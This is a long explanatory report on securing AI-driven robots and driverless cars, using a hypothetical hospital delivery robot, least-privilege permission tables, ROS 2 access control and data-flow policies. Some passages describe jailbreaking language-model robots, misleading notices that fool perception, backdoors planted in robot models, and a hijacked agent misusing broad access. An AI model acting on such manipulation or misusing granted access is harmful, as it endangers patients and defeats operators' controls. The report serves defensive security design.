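Here "backdoor" means a hidden way into a robot's systems, not behaviour planted in a model. The report appears to refer to another discovery by Makris and Finisterre, in Unitree's older Go1. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), anyone who found a public web service could see the robots' locations and camera feeds without logging in. They could also control any robot whose owner hadn't changed the default password. Makris and Finisterre confirmed this on each other's robots.

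The flaws in all three cases were in products that people had bought, so K&L Gates can fairly describe them as security failures "already observed in the field". But security researchers or a curious customer found them, and none of the reports describes an injury. Even so, Azdoufal's case was more serious than a laboratory test, because strangers' data reached his laptop. K&L Gates says at one point that the thousands of household robots were in American homes, but his count covered 24 countries.

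The Verge mentions one malicious takeover, in which hackers used Ecovacs robot vacuums in 2024 to chase pets and shout racist slurs at people. The jailbreaks of language-model robots, by contrast, all come from experiments. The lack of recorded attacks may be partly because jailbreaks are hard to notice. A jailbreak may look like an ordinary order from an authorized user, whereas a stolen login can leave an unfamiliar address in the records.

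### Are most compromises ordinary security failures?

The cases support this claim. Nine of the ten Go2 weaknesses are outside the AI model, and the three cases in the US determination all involve ordinary flaws. One of Laflamme's findings was in the G1's AI chatbot service, but the fault was a poorly checked file upload, not the model's output. Ordinary flaws can also give an attacker more power than jailbreaks, because someone with full control of a robot's computer can ignore or remove the model's safety rules instead of having to get around them with prompts. Huang, Li and colleagues likewise say that even a perfectly aligned model can't make up for weak authentication.

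The published cases aren't a representative sample. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to obtain. Robots that take open-ended spoken orders are also fairly new, and jailbreaking only works on robots that run an AI model. The share of past cases that involved ordinary flaws is therefore a poor guide to the threats facing future robots that take such orders.

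Others reply that AI widens what a compromise can achieve, which can mean two things. The first is that AI helps the attacker. In *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, Lichtenberg (2026) argues that coding assistants let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws. He also quotes an executive at Thales, which sells security products, who warns that AI can "amplify those weaknesses" when access controls are poor. Azdoufal's experience supports part of this, because the assistant helped him understand DJI's system, but he is a software engineer who leads AI strategy at a company. The number of robots he reached depended on the missing permission check, so someone doing the same work by hand would have reached just as many.

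The second meaning is that AI makes a captured machine more useful to an attacker. Laflamme warns that someone who controlled a G1 could spy on people, disable its collision detection or plant a backdoor in its AI models. If an intruder planted a backdoor in the hospital robot's models, the robot could still misread one particular door after the hospital had changed every password. An intruder who copied the models could also use them to design better adversarial examples, with the full knowledge of the models that attackers in a corridor usually lack. These are reasonable inferences from the access that researchers obtained, but the published accounts of these takeovers don't report anyone doing either.

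Ma and colleagues argue that many robot failures come from mismatches between the parts, rather than from flaws in the language model or conventional flaws in the machine. An instruction can make sense in words but be dangerous in practice, and a movement that is safe in one place may cause harm in another. Their account fits the jailbreaks that Huang, Yang and colleagues built from harmless-looking steps, but it adds little to the DJI case, which a missing permission check explains completely.

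The hospital should fix the ordinary flaws first, because engineers know how to fix them and a single one can give an attacker control of the whole robot or fleet. Those repairs would also keep intruders from tampering with the models, but they wouldn't stop a visitor who is allowed to talk to the robot from getting it to block the fire exit.

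## What should an autonomous machine be permitted to do?

If software outside the language model rejects every stopping place near a fire exit, a visitor can't talk the hospital robot into blocking one. Security engineers call the general principle least privilege, which means giving each user, program or machine only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it.

The May 2026 guidance on agents from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners turns this idea into a series of controls. They suit office software, because a program can usually wait for permission. A car on the road keeps moving while it waits, so some of the controls need changing for vehicles and robots.

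### From identity to approval

Under the guidance, if a nurse on Ward 4 ordered a box of antibiotics, the robot would have to pass several checks before the pharmacy hatch opened.

To identify itself, each robot needs its own secret key and a certificate that ties the key to that machine. Before each sensitive request, it signs a new message with the key, so an attacker cannot reuse a recording of an earlier exchange. It may also have to prove that it is running the expected, unmodified software. If every robot shares a key, as in the Unitree Go2, an attacker who extracts it from one robot can use it against the others.

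The hospital keeps a registry of trusted agents and their roles, and refuses any key that isn't on it. Staff regularly compare the registry with the robots in use, because a robot the hospital has sold should no longer be able to open the pharmacy.

The robot then receives a credential that works only for this job and expires when the job ends, so anyone who copies it afterwards cannot use it.

A policy decision point, the component that allows or refuses each requested action according to written rules, makes the actual decision. It extends the two-part check that DJI's and Unitree's clouds got wrong:

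allow(request) = yes, only if the identity is genuine, the registry lists it, the credential is still valid, the role covers this action, the conditions hold now, and any required approval is present

The guidance calls for this check on every request and for dividing the work among roles such as "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator". In the robot, the reader would process speech and camera images, the orchestrator would plan, and the actuator would carry out a short list of commands. A misleading notice that fooled the reader could not directly move the robot, but the orchestrator might still act on the reader's false description.

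No agent may change its own permissions. If one agent passes a task to another, the handover needs an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

Finally, some actions need a person's approval. The system's designers or operators decide which ones, based on how much harm an action could do, how likely the harm is and whether anyone could undo it. The agencies suggest that several agents should agree on moderate-stakes actions, and that a person should also approve high-stakes ones. The agents' agreement is less reliable if they all run the same model, because one notice could fool them all.

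### The confused deputy and the stale "allow"

The guidance describes an organisation that lets an agent handle purchasing and, to save time, gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only when it first goes into service. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its usual work, so nobody notices for some time.

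This is a confused deputy, like the agent that cleared the firewall logs. It also involves a stale "allow", a decision to grant access that stays in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. The organisation judged the agent safe on its first day and never reassessed it.

These faults need different repairs. Checking every request would catch the stale decision, but checking only the agent's identity wouldn't stop the confused deputy. When a visitor tells the hospital robot to take its medicines to the lobby, the robot can present a valid certificate and a current credential, and it has permission to carry medicines. The request therefore has to include proof of who gave the order. A voice isn't enough, since people can imitate or record one, but the nurse could tap a staff badge on the robot while speaking.

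### A permission table for the hospital robot

A hospital could write its rules in a table like the one below. The numbers are illustrative, and a real hospital would set its own after testing its robots in its corridors.

| Action | Place, speed and time | Who may order it | Who must approve | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver linen or meals | Mapped corridors, up to 1 m/s, order valid for an hour | Any identified member of staff | Nobody | Robot stays put and gives the reason |
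| Deliver medicines | Pharmacy to a named ward, up to 1 m/s, order valid for 30 minutes | A nurse on that ward | A pharmacist | Drawer stays locked |
| Change a destination | Robot stationary, order still valid | The person who placed the order | A pharmacist, if the load includes medicines | Robot keeps the original destination |
| Open a door or call a lift | Current route only, within 2 m | The robot's planner | Nobody | Robot waits clear of the door and calls a porter |
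| Park | Marked bays, none near a fire exit | Any identified member of staff | Nobody | Robot goes to the nearest free bay |
| Drive by remote control | From a standstill, up to 0.3 m/s, for five minutes | The technician assigned to the fault | A member of staff who can see the robot | Robot stays still and staff push it clear |
| Act on another robot's message | Reports of blocked corridors and requests to give way | A registered robot in the same fleet | Nobody | Robot ignores the message and uses its own sensors |
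| Install software | Docked, motors off, at an agreed time | The maker's release team | The hospital's equipment manager | Robot keeps its current version |
| Change a permission or speed limit | Docked, motors off | The hospital's safety officer | A second officer, never the robot | Old limit stays in force |
| Stop | Anywhere, at any time | Anyone | Nobody | Refusal isn't possible |

An office program that is denied permission to act can just do nothing, but a robot may be halfway through a fire door, where doing nothing could block it. Every refusal therefore needs a safe outcome. Stopping should never need permission, even though this lets any passer-by delay a delivery.

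**Software updates** are the most powerful permission in the table, because new software can replace all the other rules. The robot should accept only updates signed by the maker, but a signature doesn't show that a version is current. An attacker could offer an old signed version with a known flaw, so the robot should refuse older versions by default. The guidance also recommends being able to return to an earlier version when a new one causes problems, so the hospital needs a separate, approved route for that. Requiring the hospital's approval also has a drawback, because every day of delay leaves a known flaw open.

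Some driverless services already have written limits on remote driving. Seven companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The trucking company Aurora said that remote staff can only give advice and that its trucks' design prevents anyone from steering, braking or accelerating from a distance (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla said it allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Waymo described a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, which staff had used only in training.

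The speed limits make connection delays less dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph, but only 27 centimetres at 2 mph.

The replies also describe several of the controls in the agencies' guidance. Tesla's software assigns staff to a car that has requested help, so they can't connect to one whenever they like. Waymo limits each staff account to the functions its holder has passed a test to use, and staff can't access the system that enforces this. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, says its system won't carry out expired commands, which matters because an instruction to go ahead may be right for only a second or two on a road. These are the companies' own descriptions,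 although Waymo says an outside auditor examined its remote assistance programme in 2025.

Robot-to-robot commands need narrow limits because a hijacked robot may still hold a valid certificate. A hospital robot can treat another robot's report of a blocked corridor as information and take a different route. It shouldn't let another robot change its destination or unlock its drawer.

### How ROS 2 controls access

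Many robots run on the Robot Operating System, now in its second generation, ROS 2. Despite the name, it is a set of tools for connecting a robot's programs, known as nodes. Nodes exchange messages through named channels called topics. For example, one node publishes camera images to a topic, and any node subscribed to that topic receives them.

Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*, describes how ROS 2 can restrict this. Each participant gets a certificate that proves its identity and a signed file that lists its permissions. A second signed file sets the security rules for the whole network. In the worked example in ROS 2 documentation's *Setting access controls*, the permissions file names the topics a node may publish or subscribe to, then denies everything else. For the hospital robot, leaving out housekeeping messages, the permissions might be:

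| Node | May publish | May subscribe to |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Images | Nothing |
| Perception model | Descriptions of the surroundings | Images |
| Planner | Proposed route | Descriptions and staff orders |
| Motion controller | Proposed speed and steering | Proposed route |
| Safety controller | Motor commands | Proposed speed and steering, and distances from a laser scanner |

Only the safety controller can reach the motors, so an attacker who takes over the camera node can't drive the robot directly. This separation depends on how the developer groups the nodes. ROS 2 applies each policy to an "enclave", which can cover one process, a whole robot or a swarm, according to ROS 2 Design's *ROS 2 Security Enclaves*. If one enclave covers the whole robot, the camera node has the same permissions as the safety controller.

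*ROS 2 Security*, in the ROS 2 documentation, states that security is off by default, so developers also have to turn it on. Even when it is on, a node with missing or faulty security files still starts, without protection, unless the developer also chooses strict enforcement. Secured nodes won't communicate with that node, but other unsecured nodes can. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that managing the certificates is so burdensome that teams often go without security.

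ROS 2 robots have also been able to keep using outdated permissions. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, assumed that an attacker fully controlled one robot in a fleet. When the fleet's owner replaced the robot's permissions file, the old file still carried a valid signature, so the attacker could save and reuse it. New rules also took effect only when a node restarted, and the attacker's robot could avoid restarting. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot could use old permissions to close automatic doors in areas where it was no longer assigned, blocking other robots.

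A partial remedy has been available since May 2022. Cabral Berenfus (2022), in *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features*, explains that owners can now give each enclave a list of certificates that are no longer valid, though somebody still has to keep that list up to date on every robot. Shorter validity periods would also help. The sample permissions file in the ROS 2 documentation, written for a tutorial, is valid for ten years, which is far too long for a delivery.

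Even when configured perfectly, these controls restrict which topics a component can use, not the content of its messages. A planner that is allowed to publish routes can publish any route, including one to the lobby. ROS 2 can therefore keep roles separate, but the hospital needs another component to enforce the conditions in its permission table.

### How far does the machine travel while it waits?

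The distance a machine covers during a check is its speed multiplied by the time the check takes:

distance = v × t

| Machine | Speed | During a 200-millisecond check | During a 10-second human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital robot | 1 m/s | 0.2 m | 10 m |
| Car under Tesla's remote driving limit | 4.5 m/s | 0.9 m | 45 m |
| Car in town | 15 m/s | 3 m | 150 m |

A check over a mobile network can take longer than 200 milliseconds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. If the reply takes equally long, a car at 15 metres per second travels 4.5 or 7.5 metres before it receives even an instant answer. May Mobility told Markey's office that its worst one-way delay was 500 milliseconds. The office found no federal standard for acceptable delay.

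The machine also needs room to brake. If it notices a hazard d metres ahead and can slow down at a rate of a, it can afford to wait only while

v × t + v² ÷ 2a ≤ d

A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7.5 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the car must start braking within (40 − 15) ÷ 15, or about 1.7 seconds. That leaves time for a 200-millisecond check but not for a 10-second approval. If the pedestrian steps out 17 metres ahead, the car must start braking within 0.13 seconds, which is too short even for the 200-millisecond check.

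Events followed the same order in a collision in Santa Monica. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a child, causing minor injuries, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A remote worker then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

A policy decision point can approve a journey in advance, with limits on place, speed and time, but it can't approve each turn of the wheel. An onboard component can then enforce those limits without further approval. Emergency braking should need no approval. Slower decisions, such as opening a ward door, can still go to the policy decision point. Human approval works best when the machine is stationary.

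### A simple controller outside the model

The learned model is a poor choice for enforcing its own limits, because anything that fools the model may also make it ignore them. Engineers can instead put a small conventional program between the model and the motors. Regardless of how the model chose a movement, the program reads a few measurements, compares the movement with fixed limits, and then allows it, slows it down or stops the machine.

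For the hospital robot, the controller could calculate the highest speed from which the robot can still stop in time:

v_max = √(a²t² + 2a(d − m)) − at

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, m is a safety margin, t is the controller's reaction time and a is the braking rate. With a margin of 0.3 metres, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared, the controller would respond as follows to a command from the model to move at 1 metre per second.

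| Nearest obstacle | Highest safe speed | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 m | 1.81 m/s | Allows 1 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.82 m/s | Slows the robot to 0.82 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.29 m/s | Slows the robot to 0.29 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | Stops the robot |

The formula assumes a stationary obstacle, so the hospital would need a larger margin for people walking towards the robot. Engineers can test a program this small far more thoroughly than a model with billions of adjustable numbers.

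The controller should have its own processor, its own distance sensor and a direct way to cut power to the motors. Neither the model nor the ordinary update channel should be able to change the controller's settings. If the controller can no longer determine the robot's position, it can apply the lowest speed limit in the building.

Deng and colleagues' experiment with three small physical robots gives some support for this arrangement. They sent forged positions to the fleet's control system, which then planned bad routes. Robots without local obstacle avoidance crashed into walls and each other. With obstacle avoidance on, the victim robot stopped working because its commands conflicted with what it sensed. The attacker could still halt the delivery but couldn't cause the crash. The experiment didn't measure how much a separate processor or sensor would add.

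A controller like this can't avoid a trolley that a laser has hidden from its only sensor, so it is sensible to add a bumper switch or a second sensor of a different type.

On a road, stopping isn't always safe, and a formula based on the nearest obstacle can't predict whether a cyclist is about to turn. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a more complicated check, in which a separate layer in the car verifies the paths its driving model proposes. Waymo (2026) describes this layer as AI-based and "non-negotiable". An AI-based checker can handle situations that a short formula can't, but it may share weaknesses with the model it checks, especially if both were trained on similar data. A car could use both, with a simple controller as the last check on speed and distance.

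### What if the person gives the wrong answer?

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The findings are preliminary.

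The companies had told Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, but his office argues that this case casts doubt on that claim. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, but it is much harder for it to reject a wrong answer to a question it sent because it was uncertain. One remedy would be to let one person make the machine more cautious but require stronger evidence to make it less cautious. For instance, a car already stopped for a possible school bus might have to wait for a second worker to agree before it moves.

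Requests for human approval can also arrive faster than people can answer them. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society quotes Waymo as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog and delayed some responses. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

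According to its letter to Markey, Waymo had more than 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time in February 2026, or roughly 43 cars per worker. If every car requested help at once and each answer took ten seconds, the last car would wait about seven minutes. An attacker who could make many machines uncertain at the same time could cause a similar backlog without breaking into any of them. A hospital should therefore plan for approvals that never come and check that waiting robots don't block the corridors.

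### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The May 2026 guidance limits agents to low-risk work because they may behave unexpectedly and organisations need to be able to undo the resulting mistakes. The argument seems even stronger for machines that move, because an organisation can't undo a collision the way it can restore a deleted file from a backup.

Keeping AI out of a risky task doesn't remove the risk if people have more accidents doing the same work. Driverless taxis are the obvious example. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). For the 170 million miles up to the end of 2025, *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on the type of crash, than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same cities. These are the company's own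 comparisons, but the differences are large.

Waymo's low crash rate doesn't show how its cars would cope with a determined attacker, because ordinary driving presumably includes few deliberate attacks. Waymo also took more than 15 years to get this far, which fits the agencies' further recommendation to start with limited access and extend it as evidence builds up.

The agencies' advice works better when applied to individual actions than to whole machines. A hospital could let its robot carry linen for several months, then let it carry medicines too once the locked drawer, badge check and pharmacist's approval had proved reliable. Taken literally, the advice would rule out even a driverless taxi service that appears to prevent injuries.

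### Should a language model make safety decisions?

CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre give hallucination as their main reason for keeping language models out of safety decisions in industrial plants. They also note that these models often give different answers to the same input, that their decisions are hard to explain, and that AI systems may be too slow for industrial control. They want operators to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

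Waymo's cars come close to what the agencies warn against. Tsui's presentation shows a vision-language model, which processes images and text, as part of the large model behind Waymo's driving. Waymo uses large models to train smaller ones that run in the car, and says the car's software mirrors the large model's structure. A model related to a chatbot therefore seems to influence where the car goes.

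But Waymo checks every path that model proposes before the car follows it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, told Axios that even the best models hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button. Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, because some rivals rely on a single model from camera to steering. Still, it would also benefit from being able to trust its own model without the check. The crash record covers the whole system, so it can't show that the language model would be safe without the check, or how much the check contributes to safety.

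The agencies' advice is also easier to follow in a plant than on a road. A plant usually has an older control system to fall back on, and engineers know which state is safe. No conventional program can take over a car in city traffic. The car's fallback is to pull over, and it needs learned perception to find a safe place to stop.

The hospital robot is more like the plant. It moves slowly and can usually stop where it is, so a simple controller can handle collision safety while the language model only interprets orders and proposes routes. But some decisions that affect safety don't involve collisions. If the model misrecognizes the name of a drug, the controller won't stop the robot from delivering the wrong one, so the pharmacist who loads the drawer and the nurse who opens it still have to check the label.

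## Who should have access to the data a machine uses and collects?

A hospital robot records the people it passes even when it follows every rule in its permission table. Its cameras film patients, its microphone picks up conversations, and its lidar maps the wards. It also stores its location history, the text of staff orders, logs of faults and refused requests, and the credentials that open the pharmacy hatch. A driverless taxi collects similar data on the street and also records where each passenger got in and out.

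Sheh, Geappen and Harriss, in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, advise working out what needs protecting and from whom, and what damage could follow. At least five parties may want the delivery robot's data.

| Party | What it may want | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital, as operator | Locations, orders, recordings of accidents | To run deliveries and investigate problems |
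| The maker | Fault logs, sensor recordings | To repair robots and train better models |
| The model supplier | Spoken orders, camera images | To run its model in the cloud, or to train the next one |
| A foreign government | Maps, conversations, movements of particular people | Intelligence, perhaps through a legal order to the maker |
| An intruder | Credentials, live video, maps | Spying, extortion or a way into the hospital's network |

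Sheh and colleagues point out that an intruder may target a robot only because it is the least protected device with access to the network. Data that seems unimportant can also be sensitive. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a review from CIIRC at the Czech Technical University, notes that motor and movement readings collected over a long period can reveal routines and the layout of rooms.

### Sending data out without letting the AI system in

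A factory may want an AI system in the cloud to analyse measurements from its machines. The easy way is to give that system an account on the factory's network, so that it can fetch whatever it needs. Anyone who compromises the AI system can then use the account too.

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre prefer a push-based design, in which a program inside the plant selects readings or summaries and sends them out, and the AI system gets no standing access. Where data has to cross into the business network, they also recommend one-way transfer and audited staging. One-way transfer can use hardware with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can travel back. Staging holds data in a temporary store between the two networks, where software can check and record the data before it leaves.

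For a fault report from the hospital robot, this would take four steps:

1. The robot sends the report to a server on its own isolated network.
2. That server removes anything the maker doesn't need and pushes a copy across the one-way link.
3. The staging server compares the copy with a list of permitted data, logs it, and holds anything unexpected for a person to review.
4. The staging server sends the approved copy to the maker's cloud.

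NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* recommends opening every connection from inside the plant, which removes the open entry points that attackers look for. This alone doesn't make a link one-way, because once a robot has opened an ordinary connection to push data, the server at the other end can reply with a command.

A cloud-managed robot needs to receive some messages, because its jobs come from the cloud. For access from outside, NCSC and its partners recommend a broker, an intermediary in a buffer zone that relays and monitors the connection. They also advise switching connections on only when someone needs them. The hospital could therefore send telemetry over the one-way link and receive jobs and updates through a broker that rejects all other messages.

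This arrangement is harder to copy on the road. A driverless taxi connects over a mobile network, often to a company that both developed its driving system and runs the service. In that case, there is no separate operator to run the staging server.

### What the vendor may do with the data

The December 2025 guidance recommends settling the vendor's rights in a contract and a data usage policy. The policy should cover where the vendor stores data and how it transmits and encrypts that data. It can also forbid the vendor from training AI on operational data, which may contain trade secrets. The agencies suggest asking whether the product can work on the premises, without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

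They also want the operator to control when AI features are on. The hospital could switch off speech recognition and let nurses choose a destination on a touchscreen, but the robot couldn't keep moving without its perception model. The contract should therefore treat each feature separately and list what still works without it.

Data sovereignty concerns which government can control the data. The agencies warn that a foreign company may have to follow its government's directions even when they conflict with the customer's interests. Storing the data locally only partly protects it, because a government may be able to order a company to hand over data it controls in another country. The surest protection is for the hospital not to send the data to the maker. If it does send the data, encryption helps if the hospital alone holds the key, but then the maker can't analyse the data.

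American technology raises the same worry as Chinese robots. Critics in China feared that a partnership between Nvidia and Unitree would leak data to the United States, according to OECD's *NVIDIA-Unitree Humanoid Robot Collaboration Sparks National Security Concerns in China* (2026). A European hospital might have the same concern about an American robot. Import bans, like the one on new foreign-made humanoids reported in Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), restrict who makes the machine but don't directly control where its data goes.

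### Why deleting a recording may not be enough

Temperature, pressure and flow rate readings from a plant are usually useful for only a short time. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warn that such data can last much longer if someone trains a model on it, because the model may store it "statistically".

A very simple model shows how. Suppose the maker's scheduling model stores only the average number of trips per night to the isolation ward. After nine nights the average is 4. After the tenth it is 4.6, and the hospital deletes that night's log. Anyone who has both versions of the model, and knows how many nights each covers, can still calculate the deleted number:

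10 × 4.6 − 9 × 4 = 10 trips

Ten trips in one night might reveal an outbreak. A neural network combines its training examples in a complicated way, so recovering them exactly is usually impossible, but it can memorise unusual ones. Deleting a recording doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The maker would have to retrain the model without the recording to remove its influence reliably. A contract that limits how long data is kept should therefore cover what happens to models trained on the data, as well as to the files.

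### A data-flow table for the hospital robot

The periods below are illustrative, and a real hospital would also have to follow its own medical and privacy rules.

| Stream | Purpose | Destination | Retention | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation video and lidar scans | Avoid obstacles | Stays on the robot | 10 minutes | Nobody in normal use |
| Event clips | Investigate collisions, near misses and requests for help | Hospital server | 30 days, or until an investigation ends | Hospital's safety officer |
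| Live video for remote help | Let a technician see why the robot is stuck | Maker's support centre, through the broker | Not stored | Assigned technician, during the session |
| Sound | Interpret an order after a nurse taps a badge | Stays on the robot | Until the nurse confirms the order | Nobody |
| Text of orders | Show who ordered what | Hospital server | One year | Ward and pharmacy managers |
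| Room map | Plan routes | Robot and hospital server | Until the next version | Hospital's building staff |
| Location history | Trace deliveries | Hospital server | 30 days | Fleet manager |
| Operating logs on batteries, motors and faults | Plan repairs | Maker's cloud, through the staging server | Six months | Maker's support engineers |
| Training clips | Improve the models | Maker, after redaction and hospital approval | Until the agreed project ends | Named developers |
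| Credentials | Prove the robot's identity | Protected chip in the robot | Keys until replacement, job credentials until the job ends | Nobody |

The model supplier receives no data here, because the language model runs on the robot. If speech recognition ran in the supplier's cloud, every spoken order would leave the hospital.

Some makers already separate these streams. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, last updated in January 2026, the company's four-legged robot automatically sends performance metrics, such as falls and distance walked, whenever it is online. The metrics include how the points on a customer's map connect, but exclude images, sound and detailed lidar-style scans. Customers with the Enterprise version can turn the metrics off.

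Service logs contain raw sensor data. Customers decide whether to send them to Boston Dynamics and whether to include images, but they can't inspect the logs because the company encrypts them. A hospital's staging server could therefore only pass or block a log. Boston Dynamics deletes service logs after six months unless it still needs them for support or product improvement. It processes both kinds of data in the United States.

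Video volume depends heavily on the upload policy. We assume that the hospital robot works 16 hours a day and has one high-definition camera producing 4 megabits per second after compression. Event-only upload sends 20 clips of 30 seconds each.

daily volume = bit rate × seconds of video ÷ 8

| Policy | Video sent per day | Daily volume |
|---|---|---|
| Full upload | 57,600 seconds | 28.8 gigabytes |
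| Event-only upload | 600 seconds | 0.3 gigabytes |

Four such cameras would produce about 115 gigabytes a day with full upload and 1.2 gigabytes with event-only upload. The smaller amount is also easier to supervise, because an employee could watch ten minutes of clips from one camera before approving them but is unlikely to watch 16 hours.

### What did the Unitree G1 send?

The same arithmetic helps in judging *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a widely cited report on the Unitree G1. The robot encrypts its telemetry, so recording its network traffic would have shown where the data went but not what it contained. Mayoral-Vilches therefore monitored the function that hands data over for encryption and read the messages just before the robot encrypted them. He captured messages for ten minutes on 9 September 2025.

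The robot connected to two servers within five seconds of starting and reconnected automatically after interruptions. It was set to send a status report of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes. Each report contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, joint positions, the programs it was running and the load on its computer. Mayoral-Vilches says both servers were in China. He found no request for consent and no way to opt out.

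He goes further in his abstract, writing that the telemetry included audio, visual and spatial data. The G1's programs did exchange such data inside the robot, and its software could stream video to a cloud service. But in *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter companion paper, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) acknowledge that their limited inspection couldn't confirm surveillance through these channels.

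The byte counts are also evidence against continuous video. The robot sent 214,679 bytes to the two servers in ten minutes, an average of 2.9 kilobits per second. That is less than half a second of video at 4 megabits per second, and too little for continuous sound at ordinary quality. The study also reports transmission rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second. Together, these would have produced about 107 megabytes in ten minutes, roughly 500 times the counted amount, but they may describe short bursts.

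The counts leave out a third connection, used by the robot's voice-chat program, so sound or transcripts could have left that way without being counted. The robot's internal streams were also unencrypted. According to the companion paper, someone on the same local network could collect sound, video and lidar data just by listening to the traffic, whether or not any of it reached Unitree.

Unitree responded to this and other security reports on 29 September 2025. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company says its robots work offline by default and go online only with the user's authorisation. Once online, it says, they send basic data such as serial numbers and health status to servers in Singapore or the user's region. PC Gamer's *Horrible news* quotes the company as saying it collects no "private or sensitive data" without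 authorisation.

The reply broadly fits the status reports, although most people wouldn't call joint positions and a list of running programs basic data. The two sides disagree about where the servers are. The robot's settings listed one address for China and another as the default. This suggests that Unitree separates regions, but it doesn't show where the default server is or who can read its data. Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot security company, so both sides have commercial interests. According to CIIRC's review, nobody has yet replicated the findings at scale across the robot's software versions.

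A hospital can protect itself without settling this dispute. CIIRC recommends treating the G1 as an untrusted device on an isolated network, sending approved traffic through a broker and running AI models on a local server. Keeping the robot entirely offline protects best against leaks, but the robot then loses updates, remote management and some AI functions. Changing the robot's software to stop the telemetry is the hardest option, because the G1 restarts stopped services automatically and its settings are encrypted. Unauthorised changes also void the warranty.

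### Does safety require sharing data with the maker?

Makers have a good reason to want recordings. Boston Dynamics says it needs sensor data to diagnose problems with Spot's perception and develop improvements. Pooling recordings from many robots matters most for rare events. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10,000 operating hours, one robot working 16 hours a day will encounter it about once every 625 days. A fleet of 500 such robots will encounter it about every 30 hours, and the maker can then correct the fault in all of them.

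That supports sharing unusual moments, which event-only upload does with about 1% of the video. But the robot has to detect the event. If a laser hides a trolley from the lidar and the robot narrowly misses it, the software may record the trip as uneventful. The hospital can add clips when staff report a problem or the bumper touches something. It could also upload a random 1% of the remaining video, which would add about 0.3 gigabytes a day. This would catch frequent mistakes that the robot fails to detect, but it would miss most rare ones.

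If the robot kept a full day of video, staff could review an incident they heard about later, but anyone who stole the robot would also get a day's footage of patients. Each recording the maker accepts for training gives an attacker another opportunity to tamper with the training data.

For a slow robot in one building, event clips and staff reports seem a reasonable default, with full upload only for a short, agreed trial. The case for wider collection is stronger for cars, which meet more varied situations and can do more harm. But pedestrians can't opt out of a car's cameras, so its maker should still have to show which recordings improve safety and how long it needs them.

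### What on-device processing, redaction and federated training leave exposed

ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists privacy-preserving techniques among the guidance's ten steps. Three approaches could let the hospital share less data while keeping some of the benefits of a fleet.

With **on-device processing**, the robot extracts what it needs from sound and images, then deletes the raw data. It can convert a spoken order into text without sending a nurse's voice to the cloud, and it can keep working when the connection fails. But the text may still name a patient and a drug, and an intruder who controls the robot can read the raw data before the robot deletes it. Large models may also need more computing power than the robot has. A server inside the hospital is a reasonable compromise in that case.

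**Redaction** removes or obscures identifying details before a recording is shared. On video it has to work almost perfectly. If software blurs a face correctly in 99% of frames, a 30-second clip at 15 frames per second will show that face in four or five frames, and one may be enough to identify the person. Clothing, a room number and the time of day can also identify someone whose face is hidden. Heavier blurring reduces these risks but may remove details the maker needs, such as which way a pedestrian was looking.

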